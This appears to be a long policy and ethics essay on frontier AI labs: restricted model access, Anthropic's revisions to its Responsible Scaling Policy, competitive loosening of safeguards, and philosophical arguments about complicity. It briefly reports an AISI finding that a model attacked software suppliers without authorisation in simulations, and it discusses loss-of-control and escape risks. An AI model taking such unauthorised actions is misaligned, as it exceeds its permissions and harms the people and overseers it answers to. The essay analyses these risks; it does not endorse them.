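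OpenAI had already taken the second approach. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Anyone can use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders get fewer refusals, and a small group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which will attack live systems that its users have permission to test. OpenAI said this version was mainly more permissive, not more capable. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), the scheme covers thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, so many more defenders benefit than in Glasswing's early months. But more users mean more accounts to steal or misuse, and outsiders can gain access even when the group is small. Within weeks of Glasswing's launch, Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders were using Mythos Preview without permission.

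### Who chooses the defenders?

A lab that decides who may use its best model gains power over everyone who needs it. Glasswing's launch partners were large American organisations. Independent researchers, who earn bounties by reporting flaws, got no access and had to compete with companies that had it. Mosk estimates that a researcher who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, though most such researchers moved to other companies' code instead of giving up. Excluding Chinese manufacturers also leaves their customers less protected, including people in other countries who use Chinese routers and cameras.

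Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restrictions concentrate control in a few companies and US agencies, and draw money and attention away from repairing software, work that would help no matter who had the model. It accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, so its objection is weaker against a head start of a few weeks than against the permanent tiers that Anthropic and OpenAI now run.

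The launch of Fable 5 gave critics a better example. Anthropic announced that it would make the model less useful for building competing language models and would not tell users when this happened. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After protests, it agreed to tell users and to pass such requests to an older model. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* infers that Anthropic thinks nobody else should build frontier models. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. Critics of its releases complain about the same harm, but a lab that tries to reduce it by controlling its customers' work will also increase its own power.

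Governments can take over the power to decide who gets access. When Anthropic first restored Mythos 5, it needed US government approval and served only a set of American organisations. Leicht points out that intelligence agencies may want to know which flaws a model can find before anyone repairs them. Foreign customers have reason to worry about losing access. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that businesses and states are hurrying to secure AI that nobody else can cut off. Restricted access could therefore strengthen open-weight rivals by increasing demand for their models.

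Clear rules would make a lab's choices less arbitrary. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes granting access to the most capable systems according to legitimate need, with identity checks, logs and a way to revoke access. But someone still has to judge who has a legitimate need, and a developer that sells to some applicants and competes with others is poorly placed to make that judgment.

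### Staying a few months behind

A lab could instead sell everyone a model slightly weaker than the best on the market. One critic of Anthropic guessed in an online debate that a model 25% worse would be nearly as profitable, and suggested that the lab could compete by making it easier to use. The lab would then have money for safety research without giving its rivals anything new to match.

Anthropic's sales give this idea some support. Its revenue grew about tenfold a year over a period when each of its flagship models, at launch, scored below an OpenAI or Google model on Epoch AI's general index. But the differences were small, and many customers chose Claude for programming, where it was especially strong. A lab can evidently do well without the best overall score, but it may not do well with a plainly inferior product.

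Weaker models can also do much of the useful work. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for businesses, customers used the generally available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Open-source projects had patched 75 serious flaws by then. The businesses patched far more mainly because they were fixing their own code.

The commercial objection is that a lagging lab would have little to sell. Stratechery writes that the leading labs have lost tens of billions of dollars on models that open-weight developers soon turn into commodities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag of open-weight models at four months, so a lab that stayed three months behind the leaders would be only about a month ahead of models that customers can download.

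Anthropic's research reasons for working at the frontier are an argument against training behind it, but a much weaker argument against training at the frontier and selling an older model. A lab that trained three months behind would not have had Mythos Preview in April. OpenAI would have been the first to reach roughly that level, and it put GPT-5.5 on general sale immediately, so Glasswing's partners would have had no head start. Training at the frontier and selling an older model preserves that head start, but it doesn't slow the lab's own research.

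### Building without selling

Safe Superintelligence has promised to sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence, so investors have to pay for everything. This makes it a direct test of the premise that a lab needs revenue. The $1 billion it raised in its first three months is less than 1% of the $141 billion Anthropic had raised by the time of its share filing. Investors may not provide the larger sum to a lab without customers, and they will eventually want a return. The lab would also lack data from real use, which is becoming especially valuable for training, according to Stratechery.

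The main risk a lab avoids by having no customers is misuse by outsiders. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists four sources of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research. The last two can arise entirely inside a company, and anyone who steals the model can still use it for the first two.

Outsiders would also have less chance to notice problems. In September 2026 AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Nobody outside Safe Superintelligence can easily say how its models would behave in such a test, or how close they are to the frontier. A company doesn't strictly have to sell its models for outsiders to scrutinise them. AISI tested Mythos Preview before its launch, and METR has examined Anthropic's internal work, but both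 needed the company's consent.

The law might not fill that gap either. Anthropic proposes that the US government should be able to block dangerous deployments and require large developers to undergo independent evaluation. The power to block deployments would not affect a lab that never deploys anything. The other duties would apply to a company without revenue only if it spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development and trained a sufficiently large model.

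### Publishing tests and methods without a model

An organisation can also try to make other developers safer without building a frontier model. AISI publishes results and free testing software, and academics build benchmarks. ExploitGym, which Anthropic supported, consists of 898 real flaws that a model must turn into working attacks. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and GPT-5.5 on 120. Such tests let the public compare companies' claims.

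This option tests the premises that a lab must work at the frontier to have influence and that competitors will copy its standards. METR helped develop safety frameworks without building a model, which suggests that some influence is possible from outside. But AISI could not have compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 if nobody had built them, and outside researchers rarely get to inspect or retrain the best models. If every careful developer stopped building models, evaluators would depend entirely on less careful ones for access.

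Publication can also help the wrong people. A benchmark that measures how well models build attacks gives developers something to train towards, and a safety method can make products much easier to sell, as RLHF did. Anthropic shares the code-scanning tools from Glasswing only with qualifying security teams that request them. This limits what the public learns about the tools, but it also makes them harder for attackers to get.

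### How the options compare

The table compares each option with releasing the best model to everyone.

| Option | Misuse | Rivals' speed | Safety research | Public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Lower for weeks or months, apart from leaks | Little to distil, but the announcement shows what is possible | Kept in full | Depends largely on what the lab reports |
| Staying slightly behind | Adds little to what is already on sale | Little new to copy | Kept if the lab still trains at the frontier; otherwise months late | Good about the model on sale, poor about anything better |
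| Building without selling | Much lower, unless someone steals the model | No outputs to distil, but rivals may react to rumours and funding | Kept while investors pay, without data from customers | Very poor unless evaluators get in |
| Tests and methods only | No model to misuse, though some tests may help attackers | Usually little effect | Limited by access to other developers' models | Good |

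A lab can combine most of these. Between April and June 2026, Anthropic trained at the frontier, gave its best model to defenders, sold weaker ones to the public and supported public benchmarks. Suppose continuing this way would have cut its chance of building the decisive system from a third to 30%, without reducing its influence on rivals. As calculated earlier, that would have raised overall risk from 25% to 25.5%. Continuing would therefore have been safer if selling the best model to everyone raised everyone's risk by more than a relative 2%.

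## Does competition weaken the careful lab's own standards?

The break-even calculation used a fixed 15% risk of disaster for the careful lab. But a lab that competes for customers, staff and investors may cut its precautions to keep up. If competition raised the lab's risk to 20%, the argument would fail once its presence increased everyone's risk by more than 12.5%, instead of the earlier threshold of 20%. If the lab's risk reached 30%, it would be no safer than its rivals, and apart from any copying there would be no gain to offset the speed-up.

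Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is the best record of this competitive pressure. Anthropic set out in advance what it would do if its safeguards fell behind, and later publicly changed that plan.

### From a pledge to pause to a conditional delay

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying releases whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to meet the next level's requirements. As late as 2025, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, it told the public that it would not build or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place that kept the risk acceptable.

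The original exception was narrow. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. Version 2, in October 2024, widened the exception so that the other developer no longer had to be malicious or the catastrophe imminent. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including its own share, and press the US government to act.

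On 14 May 2025, Anthropic made a smaller change to its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop people from stealing a model's parameters. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. According to Anthropic's list of changes, a revised footnote excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. The old requirement may have been unrealistic, but Anthropic weakened it just before having to meet it.

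Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic also moved its most demanding security standard, protection against theft by state-level attackers, from its own obligations to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It dropped the nearer of its two thresholds for automated AI research, a model able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It also dropped the commitment, tied to that threshold, to make a written case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

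Anthropic has retained a promise, quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*, to hold back development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". OpenAI and Google have usually matched Anthropic within weeks, so Anthropic will seldom have such a lead. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has one.

| Version | If safeguards fall behind | Exception |
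|---|---|---|
| 1 (September 2023) | Pause training or delay release | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a catastrophe |
| 2 (October 2024) | Pause training or delay release | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3 (February 2026) | Keep existing protections; delay further work only with a significant lead | None needed, since the stricter measures are recommendations |

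Anthropic did not remove any protection already in place. It promised to keep at least its ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals did. It also kept the executive who oversees compliance, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside check on whether it had followed its main procedures.

Version 3 added two kinds of document, risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The risk reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explain why the company went ahead. They also cover models used only inside the company if these pose significant extra risks. The roadmap lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but achievable and does not treat them as binding. Version 3 also contains the promise, described earlier, to try to match a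 competitor's more effective safeguards at similar cost.

Anthropic has met at least one of the roadmap's goals on time. In February it set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters that matched all its bug bounty participants combined. It was only moderately confident it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. Anthropic judged its own success, but it had at least published the standard beforehand.

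### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea for responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the work on version 3. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the change will reduce risk and says he had pushed for it since February 2025. He writes in a personal capacity and accepts much of the responsibility for the change.

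Karnofsky argues that the old thresholds distorted Anthropic's assessment of its models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop work, perhaps for years, with little visible benefit to the public. Staff therefore felt enormous pressure to conclude that the model lacked the dangerous ability or that the safeguards were nearly ready. He does not think they made unreasonable judgements, but he had felt the pressure himself.

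The requirements were also out of reach. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to secure the models against state-backed thieves by then, except by pausing or by restricting deployment so severely that it amounted to a pause. Teams facing an impossible target could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope. He thinks people work harder towards a goal they can reach, as a runner in a 5-kilometre race does better chasing a personal record than a world record. He cites the company's misuse filters as a success, and believes they would have been weaker without the policy.

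His next argument concerns a "grey zone" in which a lab can neither show that a model is safe nor convince others that it is dangerous. Nine months after Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections against biological and chemical weapons, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite considerable effort that included a large randomised trial. The original plan assumed that a lab would cross a recognisable line and could then persuade governments to act. If the grey zone lasts for years, a lab that pauses on entering it will have no persuasive evidence to show them.

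Karnofsky also rejects the idea that AI companies are caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would hold back if it could trust the others. He believes some companies not far behind the frontier would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. They would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit, while Anthropic would look deluded. A company that is winning is also a more credible advocate of a slowdown than one that has dropped out.

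He does not rule out a unilateral pause. He has a private document describing circumstances that might call for one, but he does not trust anyone to specify them well enough in advance for a binding promise. He also objects to keeping the old text and later invoking its exception. He expects that this would alarm nobody and would teach other developers that a lab can drop its commitments as soon as they become inconvenient.

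The argument about distorted assessments is the strongest of these, because it explains how a strict promise can make a company less honest about danger. The argument about rivals is a weaker reason to give up every unilateral pause. Karnofsky does not name the companies he has in mind, and judging by the formal models discussed earlier, a rival may respond to restraint if it also fears a disaster. His point about impossible goals is a reason to replace a bad requirement, but Anthropic could have replaced it with a smaller fixed commitment.

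Williams and Freund suggest several such commitments, including minimum staffing or spending for the roadmap's safety goals and board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. Their first reaction to version 3 was rather negative but improved as they studied it. They preferred an honest policy to a pledge to pause that they already doubted Anthropic would keep, and they valued the new reports on internal models. But they think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the model is extremely capable and the report is significantly redacted. With the company's consent, METR has since reviewed parts of Anthropic's reports without waiting for those conditions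 to be met.

### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but some of its staff had described it as much more binding. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, telling a critic that the policy set out "very clear" conditions for pausing. Oliver Habryka, who had earlier called the company another player in an arms race, says employees told him more than a dozen times that Anthropic could not back out of the policy. Drake Thomas, another employee, concedes that statements by staff in 2023 and 2024 showed poor judgement and deserve criticism, and says he was among those at fault.

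People made decisions based on these statements. Thomas accepts that the policy played some part in recruiting people worried about safety, though he thinks talk of staying behind the frontier mattered more. Mowshowitz sees the same pattern in both cases: supporters formed a strong impression, Anthropic benefited from it and did not correct it, and the company later pointed out that it had never strictly promised. He welcomes the company's openness in announcing the change early, but argues that it should still lose some trust. Habryka agrees that the company was right to abandon an unworkable policy and that companies should be held accountable for breaking their promises.

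Mowshowitz also points out that version 3 allows Anthropic to be the first to reach a dangerous level with lowered safeguards, whereas version 2 allowed it to lower them only if someone else had reached that level or was about to. The added danger might then be large, since no comparable model would exist yet.

This loss of trust also weakens other parts of the argument for releasing. Rivals have less reason to match a commitment that a company may withdraw, and a government negotiating a slowdown has less reason to accept the company's word. The new promises may be more realistic, but Anthropic has shown that it will revise a promise when keeping it becomes too burdensome.

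### If only law can solve it

Anthropic defended version 3 by saying that it could not keep the industry's risk low by itself. By that reasoning, it has a duty to seek laws that bind everyone. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that AI companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years and were to blame for the race. He argued that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. He called Anthropic the most striking case because it had talked the most about safety. Williams and Freund more mildly criticize Anthropic's advocacy as falling short of what its own reasoning requires.

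Tegmark's charge is too broad to fit Anthropic exactly, since the company endorsed California's SB 53 before it passed. But the charge gained more support in October 2026, when *Politico* published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival proposal in Congress, and might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. Safety advocates reacted angrily, and Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

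Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft had gone to a few congressional offices that wanted to see the company's ideas written as legislation. He said it left out some measures that Anthropic would like enacted, partly because the newest ideas, such as those in Amodei's September essay on slowing down, were not ready. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that lawmakers treat a bill circulated to them as a request, so a weak draft makes them think the company wants less. If Anthropic relaxes its own rules on the grounds that only regulation can work, and then circulates a weak bill, neither its policy nor the law does what the old pledge was supposed to do.

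### Pointing at the other lab

Version 2's exception was based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other available models already create. The idea makes some sense for misuse. If attackers can already download an equally capable model without safeguards, they will mostly respond to one lab's strict filters by going elsewhere.

It works much less well for misalignment, because a rival's dangerous system does not make a lab's own system less likely to escape control. In the earlier example where either of two labs could cause the disaster, the combined risk was 40.5%. If the careful lab lets its own risk rise from 15% to 25% because the rival's is 30% anyway, the combined risk rises to 47.5%.

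Even for misuse, two labs with such clauses can release each other from their promises. Suppose both have adopted the wording of version 2 and are a few months from a threshold that requires safeguards they need two years to build. Lab A expects Lab B to cross the threshold without the safeguards, so it lowers its own requirements. Lab B expects the same of Lab A and lowers its requirements too. Both then cross as expected, and both have followed their policies, although each might have waited if it had expected the other to wait.

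OpenAI added a clause of this kind to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause includes conditions that Anthropic's version 2 lacked. OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has changed, admit publicly that it is adjusting its requirements, and judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

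The last condition would stop a downward spiral if labs could measure each other's safeguards accurately. A lab that blocks 95% of dangerous requests could drop to 91% if its rival blocks 90%, but the rival, still at 90%, could not then use the clause itself. Labs cannot measure each other's safeguards that accurately, though, and Karnofsky says Anthropic finds it very hard to know the state of its competitors' protections.

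Suppose instead that both labs block 95% of dangerous requests, that each underestimates the other by two percentage points, and that each aims to stay one point above its estimate. Lab A thinks Lab B blocks 93% and cuts to 94%. Lab B thinks Lab A now blocks 92% and cuts to 93%. After five cuts each, they block 86% and 85%. The share of dangerous requests that gets through has roughly tripled, and each lab still believes it is the safer one. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would catch this only if the labs measured the total change from the starting point, because each cut is only a point or two.

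Version 3 requires Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, to approve the risk report if the company relies partly on marginal risk in deciding to proceed. This makes the reasoning harder to hide, but it does not prevent the spiral, because directors rely on the same uncertain estimates of what rivals are doing.

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would loosen their policies after seeing Anthropic do it. Version 3 cannot have caused the clearest retreats elsewhere, because OpenAI added its clause in April 2025 and xAI removed its capability thresholds that August, both before version 3 came out. Those retreats suggest that companies were under similar pressure even without Anthropic's example. It is unclear whether version 3 has since led any company to weaken its policy. A later retreat would be weak evidence that it had, unless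 the company cited Anthropic's decision or copied its wording.

### What happened when the threshold arrived

On 10 November 2026, less than nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, one of the points at which the pledge would have mattered. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy defined the higher of its two research thresholds the same way. Karnofsky writes that people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at that level, which he thought unachievable without something like a pause. Under version 3, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to pursuing the relevant goals in its roadmap.

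Under the old text, Anthropic would probably have had to pause, invoke the exception or argue that it had not yet reached the threshold. It had some room to argue this, because it based its decision on forecasts. Zinner notes that a day earlier, in a system card (its report on a new model's abilities and tests), Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The announcement fits Karnofsky's theory that a company will speak more openly about danger when doing so has milder consequences for the company. It fits the critics' theory equally well, since Anthropic removed the requirement to pause before it reached the threshold.

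Then, on 30 November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, to gain time for better security. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also describe a delay in training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, instead describes a pause on the release, and reports that the company's shares rose on the news.

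The delay is the best recent evidence that competition has not entirely eroded Anthropic's standards. No rule in version 3 clearly required it, and the company probably chose it before its shares began trading, or otherwise less than two weeks after. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit error if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. But six weeks is short compared with the years Karnofsky estimated it might take to meet the old security requirement, and the rise in the share price does not suggest that investors expected the delay to be costly.

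Anthropic has also defended a standard that lost it business. Early in 2026 it refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios reports that the Defense Department cut back its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and that OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours. In the following days Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts. Customers could easily understand that dispute. They are much less likely to notice whether a lab has protected its models against a foreign intelligence service, so the market supports the standards that matter most for catastrophic risk less strongly.

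### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation.

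Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that CAIS supported the statement with three more specific charges: that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, the CAIS newsletter, that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, and they put the share sale at over $81 billion, the largest ever.

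The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians. Safety researchers such as Nate Soares and Geoffrey Irving signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Some signatories have competing interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI. This range of signatories shows that distrust of Anthropic extends well beyond people who want AI development to stop. It also explains why the statement proposes no alternative, since Verdon and Soares would want nearly opposite ones.

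Two Anthropic staff members had answered some of the charges before the statement appeared. Karnofsky addressed the weakened pledges, and Cimino addressed the draft bill. The word "quietly" describes version 3 poorly, since Anthropic announced it on its website and Karnofsky defended it at length. It fits the 2025 footnote on insiders better. The leaked bill supports the charge about lobbying, but the charge leaves out Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53.

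The first charge accurately describes Anthropic, which warns about self-improving AI while trying to stay at the frontier. But Anthropic has always defended this bet, so pointing out the tension doesn't show that the bet is wrong. Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, raised the deeper objection in a comment that Constantin quotes, warning of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". A lab that believes this can justify almost any lowering of its standards as necessary to stay ahead of somebody worse.

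### Do careful labs make risky releases look normal?

A careful lab might also change what other people consider acceptable. When the company with the best reputation for safety sells a model it describes as potentially dangerous, a less careful company can cite that to defend selling its own.

Marginal-risk clauses make this a formal rule, because each release raises the danger against which a company measures the next one. Moonshot used similar reasoning in October to defend the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, comparing them with those of closed models already on sale. In February's dispute over version 3, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warned of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development and faster development encourages companies to loosen them again.

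The people inside a lab can get used to danger too. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this happening at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her book on the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Engineers had found damage to the rocket seals after earlier flights. Because those shuttles returned safely, the engineers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

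Anthropic could make the same mistake if it treats a series of releases without catastrophe as proof that its safeguards work. METR attributed the low risk in July mainly to the models' limited abilities, so a good record up to then is weak evidence about more capable successors. In comments on version 3 that Mowshowitz quotes, Chris Painter of METR liked the risk reports but feared that without fixed thresholds, danger might build up slowly with no single moment that set off an alarm.

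A lab's reputation for care may not have much effect on its rivals. Google relaxed its approach to chatbots because ChatGPT threatened its business, and the threat would have been the same whatever Google thought of OpenAI's safety record. OpenAI's military deal shows that Anthropic's refusal to allow a use did not make it unacceptable to other labs, so Anthropic's approval may do little to make a use acceptable to them. A release can also make precautions look normal, for example when a popular model with strict filters shows that customers will tolerate them.

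The effect probably depends on what the lab tells the public about the danger. Under version 3, Anthropic could conclude in a published risk report that the industry's risk is unacceptably high and release its model anyway. Williams and Freund expect such a report to provoke much less reaction than a pause would. Readers would get an honest warning, but they would also see the industry's most safety-minded company decide that the warning was no reason to stop.

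## Is it a good moral reason that someone worse would do it anyway?

Even if a careful lab's releases lower the total risk, releasing could still be wrong. In the 1970s, philosophers closely examined the defence that someone worse would otherwise do it, using the example of weapons research.

### George's job offer

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist who has just finished his doctorate and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and their small children suffer from the strain. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without him and that the job would go to a rival with no scruples, who would probably pursue the research with more zeal. The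 older chemist is offering to help partly because this rival alarms him.

Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much they add to overall happiness, would tell George to accept the job. Williams disagreed with both this answer and the reasoning behind it. Utilitarians hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, a doctrine he called negative responsibility. Under this doctrine, George's duty depends on other people's plans, so he must spend his working life on something he deeply opposes because a zealot wants the job. Williams thought that people cannot treat their deepest commitments as one satisfaction among many, to give up whenever doing so would increase overall happiness. He saw demanding this of George as an attack on his integrity, the connection between his convictions and his actions.

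Williams did not think integrity always outweighs consequences. In his second case, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visitor, shoots one. Williams supposed that utilitarians are probably right that Jim should shoot, though not obviously.

A safety-minded researcher who trains frontier models is in something like George's position. The comparison fits a lab's founders less well. Williams conceded that such examples leave out other courses of action and how the person got into the situation. The weapons laboratory was already running when George came to it, but some of Anthropic's founders had helped start the language model race before they joined it as competitors.

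### Glover on making no difference

Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that someone else would do it anyway in a 1975 essay, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He pointed out that a hired killer could use it too, since somebody will always take the job. But he thought that people who judge acts by their consequences, as he did, would find it very hard to refute.

Glover first dealt with a weaker excuse, that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they have some moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but together the thefts leave them all as hungry as before. Glover concluded that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction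 of it, even if nobody can detect that fraction. If five labs' releases together shorten the world's time to prepare by a year, an equal share is about ten weeks per lab.

Other harms happen all at once, when enough people have contributed. Kagan (2011) argued that an act that will probably change nothing may still have a small chance of triggering the harm, and that this chance counts against the act. *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988) withdrew Parfit's earlier claim that we sometimes have to judge acts by what a group does. On this view, a critic of one AI lab has to show what that lab adds to the risk, at least in expectation.

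George's excuse is stronger than the bandits', because his rival would do the whole job. A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover rejected this reply, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons. A full description of George's act includes the fact that someone equally qualified would otherwise take the job. If everyone in exactly that position accepted, the research would go ahead just as it would if they refused.

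Glover thought the side effects of George's choice offered a better reply. George might do something more useful elsewhere. If he refuses on principle, he slightly weakens the standing of weapons research among his colleagues, whereas a rival who lost the job to him would only complain about the job market. Refusing also lets him campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and deliberately works slowly, he has to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. But Glover admitted that these effects will not always be enough to justify refusing, especially for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers.

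The same reasoning later became common in career advice. The charity 80,000 Hours popularised the idea that people should count only the difference between what they would do in a job and what the next candidate would do. Counting this way reduces both the harm attributed to taking a bad job and the good attributed to taking a useful one. The rejected candidate may also do similar work elsewhere. If George accepts, his zealous rival may join another weapons laboratory, just as a researcher who misses out on a job at Anthropic may go to OpenAI. 80,000 Hours has itself advised against taking seriously harmful jobs in nearly all cases, even when the overall benefits seem to outweigh the harm.

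### Risk without consent

A consequentialist who accepts the figures has a very strong case for taking part. In the first version of the break-even calculation, the careful lab lowered the risk of disaster by five percentage points, before counting any speed-up. If the disaster would kill eight billion people, that saves 400 million lives in expectation, which makes one person's discomfort about working for an AI company look trivial.

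The main objection is that hardly anyone outside the industry has agreed to bear the remaining risk. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned with a post that gave Huamani's *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) its title. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes Hubinger putting the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade".

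On one view, people have a claim against anyone who puts them in grave danger without their consent, so doing it is wrong even if a rival would do it anyway. In an online debate about Anthropic, one critic compared the rule against racing to build dangerous AI with the rule against murder. A defender replied that a murder victim normally lives if you hold back, whereas somebody else may build dangerous AI and kill everyone anyway. The critic answered that if several people plan to murder Bob, you still may not try to murder him yourself in a way that is slightly less likely to succeed.

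The example of Bob deals with the defender's point, because others are already after Bob. But the analogy has another weakness. A murderer wants the victim dead, while AI developers impose a risk in pursuit of something they think will benefit people, as drivers and power companies do. Society accepts such risks when they are small and limited by law, but a one-in-ten risk that everyone dies is far too large to qualify.

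A defender can also say that people would consent if asked, since anyone facing a 30% risk would prefer 25%. This works only if the lab's risk replaces a rival's. In the earlier example where either of two labs could cause the disaster, the careful lab's arrival raised the combined risk from 30% to 40.5%, and nobody would choose that. Asking people to choose between those risks also leaves out an option many would prefer, that nobody builds the system yet. Jim at least knows what the captives want, because they are begging him to accept. An AI company could find out what people want by putting its case to legislatures and waiting for an answer. *The MisAnthropic Statement* objects to the company deciding this for everyone, and rejects its attempt to gain power "in the name of the greater good".

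If a rival really would impose a larger risk, and a lab could prevent that only by imposing a smaller one, a lab that refuses out of respect for everyone's claim not to be put at risk leaves them all in more danger. People who think labs should respect that claim have to accept this result or make an exception for extreme cases, and the labs say their own case is extreme enough.

### Complicity

Being replaceable doesn't stop someone from being an accomplice. A getaway driver shares the guilt for a robbery even if the gang could easily have found another driver. The degree of guilt depends on what the person knows and how directly their work contributes to the harm. Someone who trains more capable models contributes more directly than someone who tests them for faults, though safety staff also add to the reputation that helps a lab recruit and sell.

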